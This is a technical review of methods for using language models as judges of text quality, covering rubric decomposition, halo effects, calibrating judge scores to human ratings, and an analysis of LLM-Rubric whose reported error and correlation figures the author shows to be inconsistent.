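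The widest gaps are on HarmBench, the task least like grading writing. Each of its labels is the number of people, out of three, who said that a reply carried out the harmful request, so the 0-to-3 scale comes from a single yes-or-no question. A weighted sum of nine subcriteria could easily give a middle score when all three people agreed, which may explain much of the error. On the essays, decomposition made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

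More elaborate instructions could also greatly increase the error. For GPT-4.1 on HarmBench, metaprompting raised it from 0.098 to 0.436. On the essays, metaprompting made almost no difference (0.131 compared with 0.134).

The study doesn't test a prompt that asks for a single rating. In its main result, the one-call rubric cut the error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges, but the baselines used the same rubric prompts with weaker models (GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, an older open model). The improvement therefore reflects the choice of model, not the benefit of a rubric.

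The study also does not test calibration to human ratings. An optimisation program chose the weights for criteria decomposition using 85 artificial examples. GPT-4.1 wrote each example to deserve a particular score, and o4-mini checked that it did. Dev and colleagues think the weights and the DSPy prompts fitted the artificial texts too closely. Weights fitted to real human labels might have done better. The results are good evidence against having a model invent subcriteria and tuning their weights on artificial texts, but weaker evidence against a short list of criteria that people have written. None of the five models was built to reason at length, so current judges may handle both methods differently.

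### Edits that raised agreement with people

Huynh and colleagues changed only the judge's instructions, not the human ratings. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B graded essays on 13 combinations of task and criterion, such as word choice or organisation. In one version the judge scored all the criteria in a single request, and in another it scored each criterion in a separate request. An edited version kept the separate requests and added background on the task and three example essays with high, medium and low scores.

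Adding background and examples to the separate requests significantly improved GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores on all 13 criteria. For word choice, the correlation was 0.439 with a single request, 0.452 with separate requests and 0.554 with the background and examples added, so most of the gain came from the additions. Llama's results were mixed, and the additions significantly lowered its correlation on three criteria.

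The examples have to be relevant. Each chatbot reply to an instruction had its own list of yes-or-no questions, but the examples came from other instructions with other lists. Adding them barely changed GPT-4o's correlation (0.464 to 0.471) and slightly lowered Llama's (0.445 to 0.426). More examples did not always help. When Huynh and colleagues cut the 10 to 18 examples in the overall-score rubrics to three, GPT-4o did worse on two essay tasks and better on the third. The examples for the first two tasks included explanations of their scores, which may have mattered more than the number of examples.

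Separate requests helped most with the yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.464 with separate requests and 0.167 with a single one, because it strongly tended to answer "yes" in a single request. On the essays, separate requests gave the higher correlation on 12 of 13 criteria for Llama but only 8 for GPT-4o. Mikhailov and colleagues found little average difference between separate and single requests when their judges returned only verdicts. The benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the kind of question.

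Criterion scores did not consistently agree with people better than overall scores did. When GPT-4o gave the replies one overall score, its agreement with people was 0.536, higher than with either form of the yes-or-no questions. However, Huynh and colleagues compared overall scores with human overall scores, and yes-or-no answers with human yes-or-no answers, so the figures don't show which method better predicts people's overall opinion.

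### Using disagreement among judges to repair a rubric

When judges disagree on a criterion, its wording may be unclear. Han and Kim tested whether they could use this disagreement to improve a rubric without human labels. They ran the five-model panel described in the previous section on three datasets: SummEval's news summaries, HealthBench's medical conversations and the Topical-Chat replies. The panel applied 75 small criteria, most of which a model had produced by splitting the original rubrics. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the 23 criteria the judges disagreed on most. For comparison, it also rewrote 23 other criteria with the same instructions.

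On SummEval, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.577 to 0.646. Rewriting the other criteria had almost no effect. But the panel's rank correlation with experts barely changed (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts met the study's criteria for an effect. HealthBench was a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the cases.

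The rewriting model wasn't told what the experts had meant. Suppose a criterion requires a summary to include "the important points", and judges disagree about whether the cause of an accident is one of them. If the model rewrites the criterion to require the cause, the judges will agree, but on the wrong reading if the experts thought the accident itself was enough. Han and Kim therefore suggest using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and using a few human labels or the raters' original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

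The experiment also tested splitting alone. When the judges received the SummEval rubric as a list of small criteria, still with one request for each quality, their rank correlation with experts was 0.480, compared with 0.501 for the original rubric. The difference could be due to chance. On the other two datasets, splitting did not change agreement with people.

Chen and colleagues use the same signal to remove criteria. They give each criterion a measurability score:

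measurability = (number of replies on which all judges agree + 1) ÷ (number of replies + 2)

If the judges all agree on all ten replies, the criterion scores 11/12, or 0.92. If they agree on only seven, it scores 8/12, or 0.67, and fails the strictest threshold of 0.80. On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, this filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdicts and the human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743.

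This doesn't contradict Han and Kim's result. A rewritten criterion still has to match people's judgments, but deleting one removes it from the comparison, so agreement can rise even if no verdict improves. On one group of financial tasks, the filter kept only 286 of 624 criteria. If it deletes "the argument is convincing" and keeps "the report has a title", the judge's scores become more reliable but less useful.

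Agreement among judges also did little to predict which legal criteria matched human opinion. The correlation between a criterion's measurability and its agreement with the human labels was only 0.127. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.59 on the financial tasks, but the reference labels for those tasks came from language models. Filtering criteria by agreement among judges cannot detect errors that the judges share.

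### Splitting the text into claims

"Atomic" judging sometimes means splitting the text into individual claims and checking each one, rather than splitting quality into criteria. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested this by having a judge mark answers as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer. A correct answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. Each method used a single request. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on three sets of questions.

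| What the judge does | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists and checks the answer's claims | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% |
| Applies a rubric without listing claims | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% |
| Lists the reference's claims and looks for them in the answer | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% |

The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are common misconceptions, which a judge can catch by checking what the answer states. In ASQA and QAMPARI the faulty answers are incomplete, so a judge that checks only the answer's claims can find them all correct and miss what the answer left out. Listing the claims in the reference solves this, but with GPT-4.1 on ASQA it used 28% more tokens than the rubric. Listing the claims in both the answer and the reference reached only 80.3% on ASQA and used even more tokens.

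The labels favour this result because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping half of the items in the reference, and the third method checks for almost exactly that kind of omission. Zhang also labelled 60 of the answers by hand and accepted some that were correct but incomplete, such as one that gave the date when the 13th Amendment was ratified but not when Congress passed it. By those labels, GPT-4.1 got 54 right when it listed the answer's claims, 53 with the rubric and 51 when it listed the reference's claims. These differences are tiny, and one person's labels can't settle which method is best, but the results show that the ranking depends on whether omissions count as faults. For the news summaries, the judge should list the summary's claims to score accuracy and the article's main points to score coverage.

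### The halo effect

Separate scores are useful only if they measure different things. Because of the halo effect, elegant prose might persuade a judge that an essay's argument is also sound, or a good overall impression might raise every score. Psychologists have documented the effect in human raters since 1920.

Criterion scores can be highly correlated without a halo effect, since good writers often do well on everything. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that accounts for each essay's overall quality, each judge's strictness and each criterion's difficulty, and measured how strongly the remaining differences were correlated. For the twelve judges that scored Brazilian practice essays on five criteria in one request, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49.

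Sending a separate request for each criterion roughly halved the effect. In a test on the cheaper judges, the median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six. The consequences for an average of the five scores can be estimated. If each score has the same error variance and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, then

error variance of the average = error variance of one score × (1 + 4ρ) ÷ 5

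Averaging five scores would leave 20% of the error variance if their errors were independent. If the correlations Sunkavalli measured reflect only errors, averaging would leave 45% when ρ is 0.31 and 33% when ρ is 0.16. Five scores from one request would then reduce the error variance little more than two independent scores would. A weaker halo effect doesn't guarantee that each score is closer to people's scores, and this test didn't compare them.

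The halo effect may be no worse in LLM judges than in people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that it might be worse, but that comparison used different essays and criteria for the two groups. When judges and trained raters scored the same two sets of English essays on the same criteria, the judges' median correlations were 0.19 and 0.37, while the raters' were 0.36 and 0.47 on one set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the other. Sunkavalli considers the question open because the measure is unstable, since the same raters' figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model left out the LLM judges.

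Other evidence also suggests that LLM judges don't completely merge separate criteria into one general impression. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* measured how closely scores for different criteria on SummEval moved together, on a scale from −1 to 1. The averages were 0.10 for Gemma 3 and 0.06 for Qwen 3.5, so both judges separated the four criteria about as sharply as experts did. But the judges grouped the criteria differently from the experts, whose coherence scores tended to rise and fall with their relevance scores, and their consistency scores with their fluency scores.

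Human labels can have the same problem. Rao and Callison-Burch point out that correctness ratings in the HelpSteer2 set of assistant replies correlate at 0.94 with overall helpfulness ratings. Raters may have given helpful replies the benefit of the doubt on correctness, or the two qualities may go together in these replies. If raters did give the benefit of the doubt, a judge that scored correctness on its own would agree less with the human labels than one that shared the raters' halo effect.

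## Correcting one score with human labels

Calibration to human ratings converts a judge's scores after it gives them, without changing the judge or its rubric. For example, an editor with a judge's scores for 10,000 news summaries could pick 200 at random, have people rate them, fit a function that predicts the human rating from the judge's score, and apply it to the other 9,800.

*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) lists two assumptions behind this procedure. The rated texts must come from the same population as the texts whose scores the function will correct, and neither the judge nor the raters may change in the meantime.

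### Shifts and straight lines

Write j for the raw score, h for the human label and g(j) for the corrected score. An offset correction subtracts the judge's offset from every score:

g(j) = j − (mean of j − mean of h)

This assumes that the judge is equally lenient or strict with good and bad texts, but Gemini graded strong ELLIPSE essays more strictly than weak ones.

A straight line can also stretch or compress the scores:

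g(j) = a + b × j

b = covariance of j and h ÷ variance of j

a = mean of h − b × mean of j

These values of a and b give the smallest squared error of any line on the rated texts. Fitting a line assumes that one extra point from the judge corresponds to the same number of human points everywhere on the scale.

For the six texts in the first section, the covariance is 0.5 and the variance of the raw scores is 0.25, so b is 2 and a is 3 − 2 × 3.5 = −4. The line turns a 3 into a 2 and leaves a 4 as it is.

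| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – |
| Raw score | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.08 |
| After offset correction | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.96 |
| After straight line | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.82 |

The correlation with the human labels is 0.77 for all three sets of scores. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) rises from 0.46 for the raw scores to 0.75 after the straight-line correction.

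No other function of this raw score can bring the RMSE below 0.82. Texts A, B and C have human labels of 1, 2 and 3, but the judge gave each a 3. A function returns one output for each input, so all three must get the same corrected score, and the one with the lowest RMSE is their average label, 2. More human labels would make the line more precise but wouldn't separate the three texts. Separating them requires more information about each text, such as the probability-weighted mean of the judge's scores or its scores on several criteria.

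An increasing function also never changes the order of the texts, because a higher raw score always becomes a higher corrected score. This is why correlations barely moved when Mukherjee and colleagues adjusted judges' scores to match the distribution of human scores. A line with a negative slope reverses the order. For the physics marker who ranked five essays in exactly the reverse order, the fitted line is 32 − j, which gives every essay its correct mark. With a real judge and few labels, a negative slope is more likely to be due to chance in the sample.

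### Steps, categories and quantiles

**Isotonic regression** picks the function with the smallest sum of (h − g(j))² among all functions that never decrease, so it doesn't assume a straight line. The software averages the human labels at each raw score and merges neighbouring scores whose averages are in the wrong order. If ten summaries with a raw score of 2 have an average label of 2.6, and ten with a raw score of 3 have an average of 2.2, both scores become 2.4, and the corrected scores no longer distinguish the two groups.

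Isotonic regression makes the mean of the corrected scores equal the human mean on the rated sample, as *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out. It can also narrow the range of scores. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert scores to fit a separate function for each of three judges on each of four criteria, such as patient safety. The judges had been too strict, so calibration raised their scores, which ended up closer together because none could go above 5.

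**Ordinal regression** predicts a probability for every possible rating. It uses the logistic function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)):

P(h ≤ k) = σ(c_k − b × j)

The fitted cutoffs c_1, c_2 and so on increase with k but need not be evenly spaced, so the step from 1 to 2 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. The method assumes that an extra raw point changes the odds by the same factor at every cutoff. If b is 2 and the cutoffs are 4, 6, 8 and 10, a raw score of 3 gives probabilities of 0.12, 0.38, 0.38, 0.10 and 0.02 for human ratings of 1 to 5.

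Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, fitted a version of this model to the scores of six judges, using 20 to 320 human labels. On chatbot answers, the model predicted human ratings more accurately than the judges' own probabilities did, and its probabilities were better calibrated. The model can also include features such as length, so two texts with the same raw score can get different predictions. When the researchers added such features, they found that all six judges rewarded length less than people did, the opposite of the bias that early studies reported.

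**Quantile matching** gives each raw score the human label at the same position in the distribution:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

F_J(j) is the share of texts with a raw score of j or lower, and F_H⁻¹ gives the human label that cuts off the same share. If 30% of raw scores are 3 or lower and 30% of human labels are 2 or lower, a raw score of 3 becomes a 2. The method ignores which label belongs to which text, so it relies on the judge ranking the texts correctly. It would leave the reversed physics marks unchanged, because their distribution already matches that of the human labels.

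Tied scores also cause problems. Half of the six raw scores are 3 or lower, and the human label at that position is 3, so the formula leaves 3 unchanged and turns 4 into 5. The RMSE rises to 1.29, which is worse than with no correction. Using the middle of each tied group instead of its top end turns 3 into 2 and leaves 4 unchanged, as the straight line does.

### The smallest error or the human spread

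The fitted line's predictions for the six texts have a spread of 1.00, compared with 1.29 for the human labels. Minimising squared error makes the spread of the predictions r times the human spread, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels, so a judge with a correlation of 0.3 gets predictions with only 30% of the human spread. This keeps the error on individual texts low but hides how many texts are very good or very bad, and none of the six has a 1 or a 5 after the correction.

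A different line matches the human mean and spread:

g(j) = mean of h + (SD of h ÷ SD of j) × (j − mean of j)

The line that matches the human spread turns the six raw scores into 1.71 and 4.29. Its RMSE is 0.87, slightly worse than the 0.82 of the line that minimises error. Its mean squared error is 2 × Var(h) × (1 − r), while always guessing the human mean gives Var(h). Matching the human spread is therefore worse than guessing the mean whenever r is below 0.5, as it was for many of the judges in earlier sections.

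*Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) compared the two lines on recorded conversations between strangers, which the speakers rated afterwards. The table shows the average distance the scores would have to move along the scale to match the distribution of human ratings.

| Correction | 8 labels | 32 labels | 128 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
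| Line that minimises squared error | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Line that matches mean and spread | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Züfle and colleagues recommend matching the mean and spread with 32 carefully chosen conversations. This makes the scores of different judges comparable, but the best judge's rank correlation with the speakers' ratings was only 0.32. With a correlation that low, the matched scores would probably predict a single conversation's rating less accurately than guessing the same value every time.

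Correcting scores to minimise error can distort a count of good texts. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, studied workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from their own occupations, on a nine-point scale where 7 or more meant acceptable. Isotonic regression removed nearly all of the judges' offsets, but the share of responses with a corrected score of at least 7 was still wrong by a median of 10.7 percentage points, because the predictions were too close to the mean.

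Fitting the probability that a response is acceptable reduced this error to at most 0.1 points. Using the same probability for every response, without the judge's scores, did about as well, so a correct overall share of acceptable responses doesn't show that the judge can tell good responses from bad ones. Even the best judge's corrected scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings, though some of the rest was noise because each response had only one rater.

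### Seventeen corrections compared

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, November 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 17 corrections on five datasets of summaries, chatbot replies and conversations, all with human ratings from 1 to 5. Four judge models (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) produced 62,621 scores. The researchers kept 30% of the data for testing and fitted each correction separately for every judge, dataset and criterion.

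The paper's preferred method, streaming quantile matching, updates the judge's and the raters' distributions after every new label. The table shows medians over all the test groups. The raw figures are calculated from the improvements the paper reports. "Distribution gap" is the same kind of distance as in the previous table.

| Correction | Mean absolute error | Distribution gap | Exact matches |
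|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.36 | 42% |
| Streaming quantile matching | 0.53 | 0.26 | 55% |
| Straight line | 0.55 | 0.36 | 56% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.40 | 57% |
| Average label of the nearest raw scores | 0.52 | 0.31 | 56% |

Quantile matching ranked first overall. In the results table, it performed best on seven of the 15 combinations of dataset and measure, more than any other method, although the paper's conclusion gives the number as eleven. Its clearest advantage is in the distribution gap, which it is designed to reduce. On individual texts, its average error was only 0.02 points lower than the straight line's.

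The plots behind these results use each method's best checkpoint, which favours methods that refit after every label because they have many checkpoints to choose from. Subasic and colleagues report that quantile matching still beat isotonic regression when both had all the labels.

None of the 17 corrections is a constant guess, which gives every text the same score. A constant guess beat the LLM judges of Rao and Callison-Burch on HelpSteer2, one of the five datasets, so it's unclear how much of the improvement depends on the judge's scores. Calibration left the median rank correlation with people at 0.494. It closed 84% of the gap in average error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, but this doesn't mean that the smaller model became better at telling good texts from bad ones.

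A few hundred labels were usually enough. Across the methods that update as labels arrive, stopping after 200 labels gave about the same test results as using them all, and stopping after 100 gave results about 2% worse. The exception was BiGGen Bench, where every method did poorly, probably because its rubric changes from one item to the next and a single function had to cover every version.

### Too few labels, or the wrong ones

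Estimating an offset takes fewer labels than estimating a slope. If new texts behave like the six in the example, 25 labels give a standard error of about 0.19 points for the offset and about 0.33 for the slope. If the true slope is 2, the estimate could then easily fall anywhere between 1.3 and 2.7. The slope is especially uncertain when a judge uses a narrow range of scores, because the texts then provide little evidence of how much the human score changes with each extra point from the judge.

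Flexible functions need even more labels, because with few they fit the quirks of individual ratings. In *CORDIAL*, Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026) predicted the star ratings of Amazon reviews from a language model's probabilities. They measured log loss, which is high when a method gives the correct rating a low probability. On music reviews with 20 labels, a one-parameter correction had a log loss of 0.69 and a 30-parameter correction had 0.98. With 200 labels, the 30-parameter correction did better, at 0.45 compared with 0.54. Across their four datasets, it also reversed the order of some neighbouring ratings in 45% to 70% of fits with 20 labels. Star ratings measure satisfaction with a product, not the quality of the review, but overfitting works the same way with quality ratings.

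A straight-line correction soon stops improving as labels are added. In Morandi's experiment, its average error was 0.36 with either 100 or 1,500 labels, while a small neural network's error fell from 0.34 to 0.32. However, the judge was simulated with a built-in curve that no straight line could fit, and GPT-4's scores stood in for human labels, so the experiment doesn't show whether real judges need a curved correction.

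Gaps at the ends of the scale are harder to notice. None of the six example texts has a raw score of 5. If a later text gets a 5, the line predicts a 6, which isn't on the scale, while isotonic regression usually repeats its highest fitted value and predicts a 4. There is no way to tell from these labels which prediction is closer.

Choosing texts by their quality can also distort the fit. Suppose the editor has people rate only summaries good enough to publish, so the sample contains texts C, D, E and F. The average label is 3 for texts with a raw score of 3 and 4 for texts with a raw score of 4. The fitted line leaves every score unchanged, so the judge seems to need no correction.

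### Rated examples in the prompt

Human labels can also go into the judge's prompt. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (2026) includes a prompt that contains other replies to the same question, their human scores, and an instruction to "use them as calibration anchors". A fitted function changes every 3 in the same way, but a judge given examples scores each text again, so texts A, B and C could get different scores. This can make the ranking better or worse, and nobody can calculate the effect in advance.

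The evidence on putting human-rated examples in the prompt is mixed. Rated essays and background information helped GPT-4o in the study by Huynh and colleagues. Mukherjee and colleagues put two or three rated examples in the prompt of a trained judge and reached a correlation of 0.184 with human scores on medical advice. Linear rescaling of a trained judge's scores never did as well. But they tried this on only one model family, and 0.184 is still very low. Maia Polo and colleagues found that examples in the prompt worked poorly compared with a fitted function. When Wang, Wang and Halgamuge used the same 20 to 100 labels as examples, accuracy was similar to that of their fitted correction, but the log loss was 2.3 to 3.3 times as high.

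An evaluator can combine the two methods by putting a few rated texts in the prompt and using other labels to fit a function that corrects the resulting scores. A function fitted before those texts were added may no longer be right, because the same raw score can now mean something different.

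## How LLM-Rubric combines nine questions to predict each human rater

In the first section, the judge gave texts A, B and C a 3, so no function of that score can distinguish them. Adding a score on a second criterion can help. Suppose the judge also gives the six texts 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3 on another criterion.

| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
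| First criterion | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Second criterion | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 × first + second − 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The formula in the last row reproduces every human label. Real scores don't fit exactly, as this example was designed to, but it shows that a new criterion can remove error that rescaling can't. On its own, the second criterion predicts the labels less well than the first, with a correlation of 0.63 rather than 0.77 and a best-line RMSE of 1.00 rather than 0.82. Together they leave no error, because the two scores are uncorrelated, with the first accounting for 60% of the variance in the labels and the second for the other 40%. A second criterion that only repeated the first, with a 1 for texts A to C and a 2 for texts D to F, would add nothing. A halo effect therefore reduces what an evaluator can gain by combining criteria.

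A fitted combination can also look more accurate than it is, because each extra criterion lets the formula follow the labels more closely, even if the criterion is pure noise. With only six texts, a formula with a constant and five columns of random numbers would almost always reproduce all six labels. A fair test needs held-out data, meaning human-labelled texts that the evaluator uses only for testing.

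Hashemi and colleagues built LLM-Rubric on this idea and first published it in August 2024. It replaces the single score per criterion in the formula above with the judge's probability for every possible answer, and it fits a different version of the formula for each human rater.

### The nine questions

The judge was GPT-3.5, in a version from 2023. It answered the same nine multiple-choice questions as the human raters about dialogues in which a chatbot helps someone with an IT problem. One question asks for the user's overall satisfaction from 1 to 4 and doesn't describe any of the scores. The other eight ask about:

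- how natural the chatbot's replies sound
- whether the available sources could answer the user's questions
- how many of the chatbot's claims have a citation
- how many citations support the claims they follow
- whether the chatbot cited the best of the available sources
- how much redundant material there is
- how concise the replies are
- whether the number of exchanges suited the problem

These eight questions describe what each answer means. For example, on the citation question, 1 means no claim has a citation and 4 means every claim does.

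LLM-Rubric uses per-criterion scoring, so the answer to one question can't influence the answer to another. Each prompt contains the dialogue and one question, and tells the model to print only a digit. LLM-Rubric records the probability the model gives each allowed answer. Eight questions have four possible answers and one has three, so each dialogue produces 35 probabilities.

Using probabilities also avoids a problem with the question about the number of exchanges, whose answers are out of order. A 1 means too many exchanges, a 2 too few and a 3 about right. If GPT-3.5 splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3, the mean is 2, which would wrongly suggest too few exchanges. The separate probabilities show that the likely answers are 1 and 3.

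When a dialogue has no sources, the software skips the four questions about sources and citations and records zeros in place of their 16 probabilities.

### The network

A small neural network turns the 35 probabilities, written x, into a prediction for one particular rater. It works in three steps:

z1 = σ((W1 + R1) × [1, x])

z2 = σ((W2 + R2) × [1, z1])

p = softmax((V + S) × [1, z2])

W1, W2 and V are tables of weights that all raters share. R1, R2 and S are adjustments that belong to one rater. In the first step, the network forms several weighted sums of the 35 probabilities and passes each through σ, a nonlinear function such as the logistic function in the previous section. The 1 in front of x lets each sum include a constant. The second step does the same with the results of the first. (The paper gives W1 the right size for nine inputs, one per question, although its own definition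 of x has about 35.)

The third step has its own V and S for each of the nine questions. It produces one number per possible answer, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of answer k = e^(number for k) ÷ sum of e^(number) over all the answers

If the four numbers for satisfaction are 0, 1, 2 and 1, the probabilities of scores 1 to 4 are 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. If a generous rater's own adjustments add 1 to the last number, the probabilities become 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40.

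The final prediction is the probability-weighted mean of the possible ratings, about 2.9 for the first rater and 3.1 for the generous one. If the probabilities are right, this mean gives the smallest expected squared error. It also always stays within the scale, whereas a prediction from a straight line can fall outside it.

The adjustments can represent both kinds of difference between Ana, Ben and Carla, who rated the two news summaries in the earlier example. Adjustments in the first two steps could give accuracy more weight for Ana and clarity more weight for Ben. Adjustments in the last step could lower the probability that Carla gives a 5.

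### Training in two phases

Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible. More precisely, it maximises this sum over all the answers in the training data:

sum of log p(the answer that rater a gave to question i about dialogue T)

The first phase, pre-training, uses the answers to all nine questions. Hashemi and colleagues want to predict only satisfaction, but the other eight questions give the network more data to learn from. For example, if a rater often complains about missing citations, the network can learn this from the citation answers and use it when predicting satisfaction. The second phase, fine-tuning, uses only the satisfaction answers.

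In pilot experiments, training the network to predict the whole distribution worked slightly better than training it to predict a single number. Neither training phase changes GPT-3.5.

Although small compared with a language model, the network is large for its training data. Hashemi and colleagues tried layers of 10 to 100 units. With 35 inputs and 24 raters, even the smallest version has about 21,000 weights by the formulas above, most of them specific to one rater, while the training data contain fewer than 6,700 answers. To limit overfitting, the researchers chose the layer sizes and how long to train by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the network to four fifths of the training data and tests it on the remaining fifth.

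### Two sets of dialogues

The dialogues are about Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, and their topics come from Bing searches. For the synthetic set, GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of the conversation. Hashemi and colleagues produced a dialogue on each of 50 topics in five ways, which differed mainly in the documents the model could use. Three professional raters from a pool of 24 graded each of the 250 dialogues. Hashemi and colleagues excluded nine of the 750 questionnaires, leaving 741, because the rater said the text wasn't a conversation between a user and an assistant.

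For the real set, 13 of the same raters talked to three of the chatbots and then rated their own conversations, which gave 223 dialogues with one rating each. They knew whether the chatbot had helped them, while raters of the synthetic dialogues had to imagine being the user.

The results for synthetic dialogues come from cross-validation, with all ratings of a dialogue kept in the same fifth of the data. Hashemi and colleagues also trained the network on all the synthetic dialogues and tested it on the real ones. This checks whether the network still works when real people replace simulated users, but the topic, the judge and the raters stay the same.

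### Results

The table shows how well each method predicted individual raters' satisfaction scores.

| Method | Synthetic: RMSE | Synthetic: r | Real: RMSE | Real: r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random score from 1 to 4 | 1.499 | 0.002 | 1.427 | 0.011 |
| Same score for every dialogue | 0.82 | – | 0.82 | – |
| GPT-3.5's likeliest satisfaction score | 0.984 | 0.153 | 1.186 | 0.106 |
| GPT-3.5's mean satisfaction score | 0.856 | 0.182 | 0.901 | 0.143 |
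| Satisfaction question alone, calibrated | 0.801 | 0.198 | 0.784 | 0.211 |
| FActScore | – | 0.204 | – | 0.216 |
| LLM-Rubric | 0.396 | 0.401 | 0.422 | 0.350 |

The constant guess is the average rating in the training data. The calibrated single question uses the same kind of network as LLM-Rubric, including the rater-specific weights, but receives only the four probabilities for the satisfaction question. FActScore, an earlier method, estimates the percentage of a chatbot's sentences that are factually correct. Its scores aren't on the 1–4 scale, so it has no RMSE here.

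Asking GPT-3.5 directly how satisfied the user was gave worse predictions than guessing the same score every time. Calibration brought the error slightly below that of the constant guess, but the correlation stayed near 0.2. Factual accuracy predicted satisfaction no better, so satisfaction must depend on much more than whether the chatbot's statements are true.

With all nine questions, the correlation on real dialogues rose to 0.350 and the reported error fell to about half that of the constant guess. From this error, Hashemi and colleagues conclude that LLM-Rubric explains about three quarters of the variance in satisfaction. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5, so these scores don't show how well a judge would do today.

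### The error and the correlation contradict each other

RMSE can't be lower than √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the human labels, as the first section showed. On the synthetic dialogues that standard deviation is about 0.82, the RMSE of the constant guess. For LLM-Rubric's correlation of 0.401, this gives

lowest possible RMSE = 0.82 × √(1 − 0.401²) = 0.75

The reported RMSE of 0.396 would require a correlation of at least 0.88. On the real dialogues, a correlation of 0.350 requires an RMSE of at least about 0.75, but the reported RMSE is 0.422.

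The bound follows from arithmetic and applies to any prediction method. The figures for the calibrated single question satisfy it, since a correlation of 0.198 requires an RMSE of at least about 0.80 and the reported value is 0.801. The conflict appears only when the network uses several questions, and it also affects the network's predictions for every other question on the real dialogues. For the number of exchanges, human answers have a standard deviation of about 0.48 and the correlation is 0.249, so the RMSE should be at least 0.46, but the paper reports 0.232.

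A mislabelled measure doesn't explain the conflict. If 0.396 were the mean squared error, the RMSE would be its square root, 0.63, which is still too low.

The paper describes its correlation as a test of ranking pairs of a dialogue and a rater, which means pooling all the raters. This counts against another possible explanation, that the paper calculated the correlation separately for each rater and then averaged the results. In that case, if most of the variation came from some raters being more generous than others, the network could get a small overall error by learning each rater's usual score, even if it ranked each rater's dialogues poorly. The calibrated single question also counts against this explanation, because it has rater-specific weights and could have learned those scores too, yet its RMSE is barely below that of the constant guess.

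Later sources don't resolve the conflict. The conference record for the paper by Hashemi and colleagues lists no correction. The documentation for argolab's *LLMRubric*, a later reimplementation, gives no scores. In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) reran the method on the same data and got a correlation of 0.31, but don't report an RMSE.

The two figures therefore can't both describe the same pooled data. The claim that the predictions explain three quarters of the variance depends entirely on the RMSE, which gives 1 − (0.396 ÷ 0.82)² = 0.77. If the correlation is right, the predictions explain at most 16% (0.401²) of the variance on synthetic dialogues and 12% on real ones.

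The correlations are more believable. The rerun found a similar value, and even a network given the raters' own answers to the other eight questions reached a correlation of only 0.611 on the synthetic dialogues. It would be strange if a network using GPT-3.5's estimates of those answers reached 0.88.

If the correlations are right, LLM-Rubric's predictions correlated with human scores more than twice as strongly as GPT-3.5's direct ratings did, but they predicted individual scores only slightly better than guessing the same score every time. Their RMSE could be at most 8% lower than that of the constant guess on synthetic dialogues and 6% lower on real ones. The comparisons below use only correlations.

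### Splitting, fitting and the individual rater

Hashemi and colleagues also removed parts of LLM-Rubric to see which mattered. On the real dialogues, the correlation fell from 0.350 to 0.249 without fine-tuning and to 0.226 without pre-training. Removing the rater-specific weights lowered it further, to 0.198. Together with the table above, this result helps separate the effect of asking more questions from the effect of fitting to each rater.

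| | No rater-specific weights | Rater-specific weights |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction question only | 0.143 | 0.211 |
| All nine questions | 0.198 | 0.350 |

The top left figure is GPT-3.5's unfitted mean score, and the other three come from trained networks. Using all nine questions or adding rater-specific weights achieved little alone, but doing both added more than the sum of the separate gains. This would happen if raters cared about different things. The network can't learn from the satisfaction question alone that one rater values citations and another values short replies. If it has all nine questions but no rater-specific weights, it has to use the same compromise for every rater.

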